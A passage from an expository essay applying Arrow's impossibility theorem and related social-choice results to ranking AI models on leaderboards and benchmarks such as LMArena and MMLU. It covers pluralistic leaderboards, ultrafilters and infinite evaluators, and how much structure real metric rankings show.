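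The evidence that preferences really differ by language is weaker than it looks. Khalaf and colleagues measure disagreement over a pair of models by the chance that two randomly drawn language groups favour different models, with larger groups more likely to be drawn. The highest value is 47 percent, for Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 won the majority of comparisons on English prompts and Gemini won the majority in each of the other three languages, but this pair had only 54 English comparisons, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. The 47 percent depends only on those counts and on which model won each majority, and a majority in five comparisons can easily arise by chance.

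Robust lotteries keep some protection against copies. Adding variants that are no better than an existing model against any opponent doesn't take probability from other developers' models. But robust lotteries lose one advantage of ordinary maximal lotteries, because a robust lottery that is best for each of two populations may not be best when the populations merge.

### Representing large groups near the top

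*Pluralistic Leaderboards* keeps a ranking but changes the purpose of its top places. Its condition, local stability, is that for every k, there should be no model outside the top k that more than 1/k of users prefer to every model in the top k.

Suppose 60 percent of users rank six models a-b-c-d-e-f and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. The majority order is then a-b-c-d-e-f. If users try only the top three, the second group sees only its three lowest-ranked models. Because that group is more than a third of users, the condition requires the top three to include its favourite, f. The paper compares this with a population of ten equal groups in which every pair of models again splits 60 to 40 in the same direction, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the ordinary top three serves everyone well.

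Neither a Bradley–Terry model nor an ordinary maximal lottery can distinguish these two populations; the lottery assigns all the probability to *a* in both. The populations differ in which preferences occur together in the same person. The paper's method therefore collects a number of comparisons roughly proportional to *k* from each user, using earlier answers to choose later comparisons. Unlike the robust lottery, it doesn't require knowing in advance which groups exist.

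The drawback is that a higher place no longer means that most people prefer the model. In the first population, f has to rank above at least one of b and c, even though 60 percent of users prefer both to f.

The proven guarantee is also weak. For a shortlist of fixed size k, the upper bound on the share of users who prefer some excluded model to every model on the list is slightly more than 16/k, instead of 1/k. For a top ten, that bound is above 100 percent, so it rules nothing out. The guarantee for full rankings is about four times weaker still.

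The method did much better in simulations. It chooses its own questions, so the researchers couldn't run it on LMArena's existing votes. Instead, they simulated users in 20 clusters based on the Bradley–Terry rankings of 20 models in different prompt categories. When users stayed close to their cluster's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With more variety inside the clusters, it failed only for the top five, and with a great deal of variety it didn't fail. The two new methods satisfied local stability in every case. Bradley–Terry failed in only a few cases, and whether it would fail in the same way with real users depends on how well the simulated clusters resemble them.

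### The need for one order

A company that needs one system can't split its purchase among several, and a regulator whose rules apply to the ten most capable models has to know which ten they are. A published ranking also makes it easier to check that officials held every developer to the same standard, whereas a losing bidder might reasonably object to a random draw.

A buyer who needs one system, however, only has to make a choice, and usually knows things about its own needs that a public leaderboard doesn't reflect. A hospital that cares about accuracy above all can pick the most accurate of the undominated models. A company that handles many kinds of request can use several models and could divide the work among them according to a lottery's probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues show that the calculation of those probabilities can also include a limit on cost. If separate departments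 each use the Smith set to draw up a shortlist and a committee then chooses among the survivors, the result can depend on how the departments divided the candidates, as in the Formal Logic example. The Smith set should therefore be calculated from the whole list at once.

Giving up a complete ranking is harder for regulators when a rule refers to rank. The rule could often refer to a level of performance instead, so that a model's legal status wouldn't change just because a competitor released something better. This requires a meaningful scale, which the case for grades also assumes.

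If an official order is unavoidable, a lottery can produce one too, and Lanctot and colleagues have extended maximal lotteries to full rankings. But Arrow's theorem applies to any such ranking, and the order depends heavily on the rule. In an example with four models and nine tasks, mean win rate ranks the models 2-1-4-3, Kemeny's rule ranks them 1-2-4-3, and sorting by the lottery's probabilities ranks them 1-3-2-4. A regulator could adopt any of these rules in advance and apply it consistently, but would still have to explain why a developer in second place under one rule should accept third place under another.

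## Whether unlimited evaluators remove the impossibility

Each response so far gives up or weakens one of Arrow's five conditions. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that a rule can meet all five if the number of evaluators is infinite. According to *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023), Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published his proof.

Economists often model a large market as an infinite set of traders, so that no single trader can affect prices. The same idealization seems to suit tests of AI systems, since organizers can always write another prompt or run a model judge again.

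### Where Arrow's proof needs a finite number

Arrow's proof depends on the number of evaluators only in its last step, which keeps dividing a decisive coalition until a single evaluator remains.

In 1972, Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann described what the proof establishes without that last step. Their theorem uses the ultrafilters from the second ending of that proof. An ultrafilter in effect sorts coalitions into "large" ones, which belong to it, and "small" ones, which don't. The coalition of everyone is large and the empty one is small. For any coalition, either it or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of any two large coalitions is also large. A large coalition therefore stays large when it gains members.

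It follows that if we divide the evaluators into finitely many separate groups, exactly one group is large. Two groups can't both be large, because their overlap would then be large too, and the empty coalition is small. If every group were small, the evaluators outside each group would form a large coalition. The overlap of these coalitions would also be large, but it is empty because every evaluator belongs to a group. Konieczny (2013) notes in *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory* that this property is enough to define an ultrafilter, even if we require it only for divisions into three groups, some of which may be empty.

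Ordinary majority rule doesn't meet the requirement about shared members, because two coalitions can each contain two thirds of the evaluators but share only one third, which is not a majority, as in Condorcet's cycle.

The Kirman–Sondermann theorem applies to any finite or infinite set of evaluators and three or more alternatives. If a rule satisfies universal domain, collective ordering, weak Pareto and independence, its decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. The rule has a dictator exactly when that ultrafilter is "principal", meaning that a coalition is decisive if and only if it contains one particular evaluator.

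If there are finitely many evaluators, Arrow's theorem follows from putting each in a group of one. Exactly one of these groups is large, and its only member is the dictator. This argument doesn't extend to infinitely many evaluators, because it covers only divisions into finitely many groups. All the groups of one can then be small, in which case every group with finitely many members is small too.

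The same pattern appears when groups judge statements instead of ranking alternatives. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) study statements about what must or may be true. They prove that for certain sets of linked statements, a rule for combining judgments has a dictator if it respects unanimity and treats accepting and rejecting a statement alike. They too use the finite number of judges only after showing that the decisive groups form an ultrafilter. But they also cite a result by Herzberg and Eckert that under some conditions even an infinite group of judges must have a dictator.

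### Building the rule

Suppose we have a non-principal ultrafilter on an infinite set of evaluators. The rule is to place x at least as high as y whenever the evaluators who do so form a large coalition. It meets all of Arrow's conditions:

- **Collective ordering.** The result compares every pair. If the evaluators who rank x at least as high as y form a small coalition, the others form a large one, and they all rank y above x. The result is also transitive. Suppose it places x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. The evaluators who agree with the first comparison form a large coalition, and so do those who agree with the second. The members they share form a large coalition too, and each of these, having a transitive ranking, places x at least as high as z.
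- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone ranks x above y, the coalition that places x at least as high as y contains everyone and is large. The coalition that places y at least as high as x is empty and therefore small.
- **Independence.** The order of x and y depends only on how each evaluator orders x and y.
- **No dictator.** If one evaluator ranks x above y and everyone else ranks y above x, everyone else forms a large coalition, so y finishes above x.

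The rule also handles every profile, as universal domain requires. Nothing in the argument limits the number of alternatives.

When all rankings are strict, these are the only rules that meet the conditions. For any two alternatives x and y, either the evaluators who prefer x or those who prefer y form a decisive coalition, so the ultrafilter settles every comparison. If rankings may contain ties, several rules can share one ultrafilter. When a decisive coalition is indifferent between x and y, one rule might leave them tied and another might break the tie using a ranking fixed in advance. The decisive coalitions still form an ultrafilter, so the difficulties described below affect every rule that escapes Arrow's theorem in this way.

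### The invisible dictator

With three alternatives there are 13 rankings, counting those with ties, so any profile divides the evaluators by ranking into at most 13 groups. Exactly one of these groups is large, and the rule outlined above adopts its ranking. The result is therefore never a compromise between groups. Majority rule can produce a compromise, as in the earlier example of four cities, where the majority order matched none of the three people's rankings.

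Suppose the evaluators are an endless list of prompts, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that rank models x, y and z. Prompts 1, 4, 7 and so on rank them x-y-z, prompts 2, 5, 8 and so on rank them y-z-x, and the rest rank them z-x-y. Two-thirds majorities then form Condorcet's cycle. The ultrafilter rule avoids the cycle because one of the three groups is decisive, so the rule follows that third of the prompts even when the other two thirds disagree with it.

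The decisive share can be much smaller. If we assign the prompts in turn to a thousand groups instead of three, exactly one group is decisive, and it overrules the other 99.9 percent even when they all agree. With a million groups, the decisive share would be one in a million.

The same is true if the evaluators form a continuum, such as all the points on a line from 0 to 1, where an interval's length is its share of the evaluators. If we cut the line into a thousand equal intervals, one of them is decisive. We can then cut that interval into a thousand parts, one of which is again decisive, and so on. The decisive intervals shrink towards a single point, but the evaluator at that point is not a dictator, because everyone else in any small interval around the point still forms a decisive coalition that can overrule that evaluator.

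Kirman and Sondermann called this an invisible dictator. Menon's *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) explains their idea as adding points to the population, much as one adds a limit to a sequence that never reaches it. The invisible dictator is one of the added points, so it is not an evaluator. In each profile it has the ranking that a decisive coalition holds, so the result always follows its ranking.

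There is also little basis for choosing one ultrafilter over another. On an endless numbered list, there are as many non-principal ultrafilters as there are sets of real numbers. Under all of them, a coalition is large if it leaves out only finitely many evaluators, which, as Eastaugh points out, is a natural meaning of "majority" in an infinite population. But they differ on coalitions such as the odd-numbered prompts, where both the coalition and the rest are infinite. Menon suggests comparing ultrafilters by how closely their structure resembles that of an ordinary dictatorship. Even under the least dictatorial ones, some coalition containing only one prompt in every million would be decisive.

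### Unequal treatment of evaluators

Fishburn's rule has no dictator, but it can't treat all evaluators alike. In *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, Mihara (1997) proves that no rule can do so if it meets Arrow's other conditions for every profile.

The proof divides the infinite set of evaluators into two halves of the same size, such as the odd-numbered and the even-numbered prompts. One half is decisive, say the odd one. Suppose the odd prompts all rank x above y and the even ones all rank y above x, so that x finishes above y. Now let prompt 1 exchange rankings with prompt 2, prompt 3 with prompt 4, and so on. The odd prompts now all rank y above x, so y finishes above x. The same rankings are present as before, so a rule that treated the prompts alike would still have put x above y.

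The ultrafilter rule does pass a weaker test, that the result stays the same when only finitely many evaluators exchange rankings. It passes because adding or removing finitely many members never makes a small coalition large or a large one small. The rule also treats all alternatives alike, as May's theorem on majority rule requires, but it fails the theorem's other requirement of equal treatment, that all evaluators be treated alike.

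Mihara also shows that full equality is possible exactly on domains where the rule never has to compare a coalition with all the remaining evaluators when the two groups are the same size. One such domain is the set of profiles in which, for every pair of alternatives, all but finitely many evaluators agree on the order. The rule can then follow that majority, and the result stays the same if evaluators exchange rankings.

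This solution gives up universal domain, and Mihara thinks it makes the problem trivial. In AI evaluation, it would require that whenever one model beats another on infinitely many prompts, the second does at least as well as the first on only finitely many. Two models with different strengths would violate this condition. If one were better at arithmetic and the other at translation, each would beat the other on infinitely many prompts.

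### No explicit example

We can't build a non-principal ultrafilter for the evaluators 1, 2, 3 and so on by going through the coalitions one at a time, because an infinite set has too many coalitions to put in a list. The procedure would start with everyone. At each step, we would keep either the remaining evaluators who belong to the coalition or those who don't, making sure that infinitely many remain. A coalition would be large if we kept its members.

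Mathematicians get around this with the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices at once even without a rule for making them. It guarantees that a non-principal ultrafilter exists but does not identify one. Eastaugh explains that ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, cannot prove that such ultrafilters exist. Given ZF, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the claim that every infinite set has a non-principal ultrafilter. Nobody can therefore define a rule for combining infinitely many evaluators' rankings and prove from ZF alone that it meets all of Arrow's conditions.

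If the rule only has to handle a countable list of coalitions, the step-by-step method works. Eastaugh calculates how much mathematics it requires, using reverse mathematics, the branch of logic that determines which axioms a theorem needs. Arrow's theorem is provable in a weak system that roughly corresponds to computable mathematics. Fishburn's theorem for countable societies is equivalent to a stronger axiom, arithmetical comprehension, which allows a set to be defined by any property expressible in arithmetic, even if no computer program can test for that property. Some ordinary mathematics needs the same axiom, including the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence.

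However, the requirement makes the result impossible to calculate, as a version of the argument in Eastaugh shows. Suppose that, for some computer program, evaluator number v ranks x above y if the program stops within v steps, and y above x if it doesn't. Any one evaluator's ranking is easy to find by running the program for v steps. If the program stops after 500 steps, every evaluator from number 500 onwards ranks x above y. Only finitely many disagree, so any rule without a dictator must place x above y. If the program never stops, every evaluator ranks y above x, so the rule must too. Anyone who knew the collective order of x and y would therefore know whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so no algorithm can calculate the rule's results.

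Mihara reached this conclusion in the 1990s for a society in which every coalition with a computable list of members can form. Eastaugh proves it for a society with fewer coalitions. A computable rule without a dictator exists if every coalition is finite or leaves out only finitely many evaluators. But these are the same coalitions as in the example where equal treatment was possible, so the rule only has to follow near-unanimous opinion.

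### Prompts and repeated judges

Organizers can keep adding prompts, but a given model can accept only a finite number of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), there are about 10^5000 prompts of up to 1,000 tokens. Arrow's theorem applies to any finite number of evaluators, however large, so a rule that combined the rankings from all these prompts and met Arrow's other conditions would make one prompt a dictator.

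Even with an infinite supply of evaluators, every actual evaluation would use a finite sample, so Arrow's theorem would apply to the rule that organizers use to combine the results. Organizers could hope that the sample approximates the result of Fishburn's rule on the infinite population, as a large random sample does for averages and majority shares. When Vossler and colleagues assume unlimited questions, or Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited votes, they use infinity in this way, as the limit of ever larger samples.

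Fishburn's rule has no such connection with samples, because changing finitely many rankings never affects its result. The results on the first million prompts are therefore compatible with any verdict on the whole list. If a benchmark added new tests every year forever, the tests already run would never affect the verdict. Knowing that the odd-numbered prompts are decisive would help little, because half of them could still overrule the other half, and half of that half could overrule the rest of it.

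Majority shares are meaningful for large samples, but they can still form a cycle. Suppose a model judge's answers vary from run to run, and it ranks three systems x-y-z in 40 percent of runs, y-z-x in 35 percent and z-x-y in 25 percent. In the long run, x beats y in 65 percent of runs, y beats z in 75 percent and z beats x in 60 percent. With three independent runs, a majority cycle appears only if each ranking occurs once, which has a probability of 6 × 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.25, or 21 percent. This probability approaches 100 percent as the number of runs grows, because the judge's long-run majorities form a cycle.

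Borda's count always gives a ranking of an infinite population, since it can use the average number of points, but it still breaks independence.

Repeated runs also lack the variety that Fishburn's theorem assumes. Suppose organizers run three model judges without limit, and each judge always gives the same answer to the same question. The runs count as infinitely many evaluators, but all copies of one judge have the same ranking. If the three judges can have any combination of rankings, Arrow's theorem for three evaluators applies, and one judge determines the result. Every copy of that judge then counts as a dictator. With only one judge, every profile is unanimous, so weak Pareto alone makes every copy a dictator. Mihara mentions this extreme case, in which the only coalitions that can form are everyone and nobody.

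### A growing list of systems

The number of systems is finite at any time, but developers keep releasing new ones. Adding systems does not avoid Arrow's theorem, because the proof considers only three alternatives at a time. With finitely many evaluators, there is a dictator whether the list contains three systems or infinitely many.

If there are infinitely many evaluators and infinitely many systems, Fishburn's rule still produces a ranking, but that ranking may have no best system. Suppose systems and prompts are both numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Prompt 5 ranks the systems 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, then 6, 7, 8 and so on, and every other prompt follows the same pattern, starting with the system that shares its number. For any two systems, only finitely many prompts rank the lower-numbered one higher, so the collective ranking always places the higher-numbered one above. The collective ranking therefore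 has no best system, even though every prompt ranks some system first, and no individual prompt produces the collective ranking.

A real leaderboard always ranks a finite list of systems. It uses one rule for the current list and another for the longer list after the next release. Arrow's theorem applies to each rule separately, so if they all meet the other four conditions, each has a dictator. The dictator can change when a system joins, as on the earlier imaginary leaderboard that switches between accuracy and speed. If the organizers also require that a new system never change the order of the existing ones, the same evaluator must be the dictator throughout. This is because the dictator of the longer list also decides the order of every pair on the shorter one, and two evaluators who can disagree cannot both be dictators of the shorter list.

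## Whether fixed tests and metrics must satisfy universal domain

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must handle many different profiles of the same alternatives. This requirement makes sense for voters, who could have preferred a different candidate, but it makes less sense for tests. If a benchmark's organizers have stored three models' answers to the Formal Logic questions, marking them again will always produce the same accuracy ranking. Some philosophers conclude that the theorem doesn't apply when the evaluators are fixed standards like this.

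### The fixed-criteria argument

The philosopher Susan Hurley made this argument about moral values in 1985. Someone deciding what to do may find that one option is kinder and another fairer, so each value gives a ranking of the options, like a voter's ranking. Hurley pointed out that a moral criterion, unlike a person, cannot "change its mind" about given options, so it can rank them in only one way. She therefore thought it inappropriate to require a method of weighing moral reasons to handle every possible profile.

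Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of choosing between scientific theories by criteria such as simplicity, scope and fit to the data. Michael Morreau replied in 2015 that the theorem does not apply, because each theory's simplicity is fixed and so only one ranking by simplicity is possible. Jacob Stegenga argued in 2013 that the theorem limits how scientists can combine different kinds of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 that confirmational holism, the view that evidence bears on hypotheses only in groups, restricts the domain enough to block Stegenga's conclusion.

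Gordienko and colleagues make a more moderate claim about benchmarks. Their framework has a separate profile for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because the same metric can rank two models differently on different subjects. But they still consider universal domain unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics behave systematically and often trade off against each other in known ways. They add that Arrow's theorem cannot apply directly to a rule that only has to handle a benchmark's own profiles.

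With three metrics, it takes at least 216 profiles to make any three models a free triple, so 57 are too few. But Arrow's other conditions can force a dictatorship even on a narrow domain.

### Choosing a rule before the results are known

Arrow wanted a wide domain because people choose a rule before they know the rankings, which can also be true of fixed tests. Suppose a government office names ten AI systems and five tests, and publishes its rule for combining the results before it runs the tests. How each test ranks the systems is fixed, but the office doesn't yet know the rankings, so its rule needs a result for every profile it can't exclude. This may be far fewer than all profiles, for example if two of the tests measure nearly the same skill.

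The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two more reasons to consider many profiles even when the actual rankings are known. Serge Kolm suggested that justifying a rule involves asking what it would have done with other preferences. Analysts also vary the inputs to find out whether errors could change the result. Response times, for example, depend partly on how busy the servers are, so a second run could reverse the order of two models with similar times.

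A machine learning algorithm is an example of a rule chosen in advance. *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) proves a version of Arrow's theorem for algorithms that learn from several sources of data, such as hospitals. The alternatives are the candidate models an algorithm could select, and each hospital ranks them by how many errors they make on its data. The designer doesn't know what data the hospitals will supply, and the same model can do well on one set of records and badly on another. The rankings can therefore vary while the alternatives stay the same, as in Arrow's framework. Muandet leaves the domain unrestricted and assumes that error rates from different sources aren't comparable. Under conditions similar to Arrow's, the only possible algorithm then minimizes the errors for a single source and ignores the rest.

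However, Arrow's theorem needs both a large number of profiles and a condition that links the results for different profiles. Independence is the only one of the five conditions that provides this link. The economist Ian Little objected to such links in 1952. If people's tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and the new order need not resemble the old one in any particular way. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, argue that Arrow and his critics really disagreed about these links, and that the number of profiles was a distraction.

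In the MMLU data, GPT-4-1106-Preview is more accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 on both Formal Logic and Human Aging, while GPT-3.5 is faster and gives shorter answers. Independence therefore requires any rule that covers both subjects to rank the two models in the same order on both. But GPT-4's lead in accuracy is 25 percentage points on Formal Logic and only 9.5 on Human Aging, while its answers take roughly 0.08 or 0.09 seconds longer on each. Someone could reasonably prefer GPT-4 for Formal Logic and GPT-3.5 for Human Aging. This is an objection to independence, and it would be just as strong if these two profiles were the only ones possible.

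### Lists of models instead of fixed models

The organizers of a public leaderboard don't know in advance which models it will rank, whereas each of Arrow's rules covers one fixed list of candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the theorem is still relevant, because if no rule works well for one fixed list, presumably none works well for a series of lists. But this assumes that one fixed list can produce very different profiles, and the fixed-criteria argument is that it can't.

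Zhang and Hardt vary the models instead. In their version of Arrow's theorem, the tasks stay the same and the organizers can enter any list of three or more models, chosen from all the models they could evaluate. Each task ranks the positions in the list according to the models that occupy them. The universal domain condition then requires that every possible combination of rankings arise from some list, and that the rule be able to handle every such combination.

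Zhang and Hardt's independence condition applies to any two lists of models. Suppose models A and B are listed first and second on one list, and models C and D are listed first and second on another. If each task orders A and B the same way as it orders C and D, the final rankings must also order the two pairs the same way. Arrow's independence condition never links A and B to a different pair of models. The two lists can also have different lengths, so Zhang and Hardt's condition includes stability when models are added.

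Zhang and Hardt's theorem amounts to Arrow's, with positions in a list as the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that treating Arrow's alternatives as labels that can stand for different things on different occasions is not standard, and would be unwise because it makes some later work in social choice theory nonsensical. The proof doesn't depend on this reading, but the reading makes the conditions more demanding. Suppose a leaderboard places a model with secret weights above one with public weights only if it wins on two thirds of the tasks, and decides all other pairs by simple majority. For a fixed set of models, this satisfies Arrow's independence but violates Zhang and Hardt's condition, because the same task results can lead to different verdicts for different models.

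Most leaderboards have no such rule, but the extra demand still restricts them if the order in which the organizers list the models doesn't affect the result. Suppose they list four models as A, B, C, D and then as C, D, A, B. If every task orders A and B in the same way as C and D, Zhang and Hardt's condition requires the verdict on A and B in the first listing to match the verdict on C and D in the second. Both listings produce the same leaderboard, so A must be above B on it exactly when C is above D, regardless of how large the gap within either pair is on any task.

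The requirement that every combination of rankings arise from some list is also hard to meet. Suppose there are three tasks, each list has three models, and there are no ties. If we write each list in the order of the first task, the other two tasks can each rank it in six ways, which gives 36 patterns. With 57 tasks there are 6^56 patterns, and any three models produce only one of them, so it would take more than 600 trillion models to produce them all. The condition can therefore hold only if we count models that nobody will ever build. It may still fail then because, as Zhang and Hardt point out, if all the tasks are copies of one task, they rank every list of models the same way.

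### One profile with enough variety

Other impossibility theorems need only one profile. They came out of a dispute over the social welfare function, a way of ranking possible states of society that Abram Bergson introduced in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed. Samuelson claimed that Arrow's theorem was irrelevant to this function because the function needs only one profile. In response, *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences* (Parks 1976) proved an impossibility theorem for a single profile, and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently did the same. Robert Pollak published a clearer version in 1979.

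Independence has no effect when there is only one profile, so these theorems replace it with a condition that compares pairs within the profile. If every evaluator orders x and y the same way it orders z and w, the result must also order the two pairs the same way. Economists call this neutrality, but it is stronger than the neutrality in May's theorem, which requires only equal treatment of the alternatives. Borda's count treats the alternatives equally but violates the stronger condition, called here neutrality between pairs.

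Feldman and Serrano (2008), in *Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, show how little variety the argument needs when there are only two evaluators. Their example matches the accuracy and response time rankings on Formal Logic:

| Place | Accuracy | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |

Both metrics rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, so the combined ranking does too, by weak Pareto. Accuracy ranks GPT-4 above both of these models and time ranks it below both, so neutrality between pairs requires the combined ranking to put GPT-4 above both, below both or level with both. It can't be level with both, because Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 would then be level with each other. The combined ranking is therefore the accuracy ranking if GPT-4 is above both and the time ranking if it is below both, so one of the two metrics is a dictator.

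With three or more evaluators, the profile has to be more varied. Feldman and Serrano give an example in which three people rank four alternatives a-b-c-d, c-a-b-d and a-c-d-b. Majority rule produces a-c-b-d, which satisfies weak Pareto and neutrality between pairs and overrules each person on one pair. On Formal Logic with all three metrics, no two pairs of models split the metrics in the same way, so neutrality between pairs has no effect and a three-way tie meets all the conditions.

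Pollak's version works for any finite number of evaluators, but it requires that for every way the evaluators could rank three alternatives, some three alternatives in the profile have exactly those rankings. The proof follows Arrow's, except that where Arrow's constructs a new profile, this one uses three alternatives that already have the necessary rankings. Neutrality between pairs then means that the verdict also applies to the original pair. With three evaluators and no ties, the profile must contain the same 36 patterns as before. This takes at least eight alternatives, because seven contain only 35 groups of three. Pollak's condition also covers rankings with ties, which add further patterns. With 57 evaluators, no real list of models could contain enough patterns.

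The single-profile theorems matter to the fixed-criteria argument because they hold even when each criterion can rank the alternatives in only one way. After Hurley and others had questioned universal domain, Morreau showed in 2014 that these theorems might sometimes apply to the choice between scientific theories.

### Samuelson's objection to neutrality

Samuelson replied that the new theorems assumed too much. He called neutrality between pairs "gratuitous" and thought that dictatorship followed from it far too easily. In his counterexample, as Feldman and Serrano present it, two hungry people share 100 chocolates, and each wants as many as possible. Suppose the first person has all 100, and an observer thinks it would be better to give one to the second. The first person prefers the original division and the second prefers the new one. Their preferences conflict in the same way if the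 second person already has 99 chocolates and might get the last one. By neutrality between pairs, the observer must also approve of this transfer, and must rank giving everything to the second person above any other division.

The same objection applies to accuracy and speed. On Formal Logic, GPT-4 is more accurate and slower than each of the other models, but by different amounts:

| GPT-4 compared with | Extra accuracy | Extra time |
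|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 16 percentage points | 0.17 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 25 percentage points | 0.08 seconds |

GPT-4 is more accurate but slower than both GPT-3.5 and Qwen1.5. Its gain in accuracy is larger, and its extra time smaller, over GPT-3.5 than over Qwen1.5. A user might therefore rank Qwen1.5 first, GPT-4 second and GPT-3.5 third, and Borda's count gives the same order for these two metrics. Neutrality between pairs forbids this order, because the metrics split the same way in both comparisons and GPT-4 must therefore beat both models or neither.

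Feldman and Serrano don't think the chocolate example is a good enough reason to drop the condition, because an observer could consistently call all the divisions equally good. The three models can't all be called equally good, since both metrics put Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5. Feldman and Serrano also point out that majority voting satisfies the condition, as does any method that only counts how many evaluators favour each alternative in a pair. This is a good reason to accept the condition if the organizers have only the evaluators' orderings. It is a weaker reason for metrics such as accuracy and time, because the organizers know the gaps and would have to ignore them.

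Another reply, which Fleurbaey and Mongin quote from Amartya Sen, is that Arrow's own conditions imply a form of neutrality, because the first part of his proof shows that a coalition able to decide one pair can decide every pair. Anyone who rejects neutrality should therefore also question the conditions that imply it. Fleurbaey and Mongin criticize Samuelson for attacking neutrality while praising Arrow's independence. Similarly, a benchmark designer who wants the size of the gaps to count can't object only to the single-profile theorems, because independence also ignores those gaps, as the comparison between Formal Logic and Human Aging showed.

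### What decides the matter for a particular benchmark

If the organizers choose the rule after the list of models is closed and all the results are in, there is only one profile, and Arrow's theorem doesn't constrain their choice. The single-profile theorems constrain it only if the organizers accept neutrality between pairs and the results are varied enough. Even then, as Hylland pointed out, it may not matter that the combined ranking matches one evaluator's ranking in the only profile there is. A more practical worry is that organizers who have seen the results can choose whichever rule puts their favourite model first.

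If the organizers publish the rule before testing a fixed list of models, the domain consists of the profiles they can't exclude in advance. They must decide whether the ranking of two models should depend on how the other models perform or on the size of the gaps between scores. If they want gaps to count, they need a way to compare a gain on one metric with a loss on another.

If a leaderboard will accept future models, its organizers also have to ask whether anything besides the task rankings should affect a model's place. If not, Zhang and Hardt's framework fits well, but it remains uncertain how many different patterns of results future models could produce, and past results can help answer that without settling it. Muandet makes a similar point about machine learning, where researchers often assume that tasks are related. He calls this assumption a domain restriction "in disguise" and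 warns that it is usually hard to test in practice. For example, a trade-off between accuracy and speed may have held for every model so far only because the more accurate models were also larger. A single small model that is both fast and accurate would break the pattern.

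## How much structure rankings of AI systems have

Past results show which patterns have occurred so far, but they can't establish how future systems will rank. Gordienko and colleagues looked for structure in HELM's results for MMLU, which cover 23 language models and 57 subjects. They left out one model that had results for only five subjects and formed 83 groups of three to nine models from the rest, 23 by hand and 60 at random. They paired each group with each of the 42 possible sets of three or more of six metrics, which gave 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and, with 57 subjects, 198,702 profiles.

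| Property | Share of profiles | Share of random profiles | Combinations where it holds on all 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 69.1% | 34.7% | 40.9% |
| Group-separable | 76.9% | 36.6% | 34.7% |
| No two metrics disagree on more than one pair | 28.1% | 5.4% | 13.2% |
| Majority relation is transitive | 93.65% | 66.64% | 78.4% |

The last figure in the table is 78.4 percent, compared with the 0.9 percent expected for random rankings. In 46.5 percent of combinations, at least one of the three restrictions holds on all 57 subjects. Even in those combinations, the restriction could fail on about 6 percent of similar subjects, according to the paper's confidence intervals.

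### Four versions of accuracy

These results look favourable to majority voting largely because of the choice of metrics. Four of the six metrics are nearly identical versions of accuracy, and the other two are response time and answer length. If two of three metrics rank the models identically, the majority result is their shared ranking, whatever the third metric's ranking is. Of the 20 possible sets of three metrics, 16 contain at least two versions of accuracy.

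| Metrics | Sets of three | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 4 | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two versions of accuracy and one other metric | 12 | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy, time and length | 4 | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The bottom row is the only one in which the metrics measure three different things, and its rankings are no more structured than random ones. In the data, 39.8 percent of profiles are single-peaked, compared with 46.1 percent of random three-metric profiles with the same mix of group sizes. The paper gives no matching random figure for transitivity, but the shares for each group size imply roughly 82 percent, close to the 80.84 percent observed.

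The published totals also show how often accuracy, time and length produce a cycle among three models. Across all 20 sets of metrics, 661 of 39,900 three-model profiles have a cycle. At most 36 of these 661 can involve two or more versions of accuracy, so at least 625 come from the 7,980 profiles with only one version. That is about 8 percent of those profiles, compared with 5.6 percent for random rankings. The same models recur across the 57 subjects, so the difference from chance may not mean much, but nothing here suggests that real trade-offs between accuracy and efficiency make cycles rarer.

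The results are similar for the one group of nine models. The majority relation is transitive in exactly 80 percent of its 1,140 profiles with three metrics. That is the share expected if the 16 sets with repeated accuracy metrics always produced a ranking and the other four never did. By the same reasoning as before, those four sets produced a ranking in at most 36 of their 228 profiles.

### Why a search still found cycles in 51 subjects

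The majority was transitive in 93.65 percent of profiles, yet Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. These results seem to conflict, but the search for cycles used a different pool of metrics. It included only one version of accuracy, along with response time, answer length in bytes and in tokens, and two measures based on the probabilities that models assign to text. The search also covered all the models with complete data instead of small groups.

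With 22 models there are 1,540 groups of three, and with six metrics there are 20 sets of three, so each subject had up to 30,800 combinations that could produce a cycle. A subject counted as having a cycle if at least one of them did. If accuracy, time and length produce a cycle in 8 percent of groups of three, a single subject should contain more than 100 cycles from those metrics alone. The two results are compatible because a given group of three models usually has no cycle, even though a long list of models nearly always contains at least one.

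### Ties, small groups and old models

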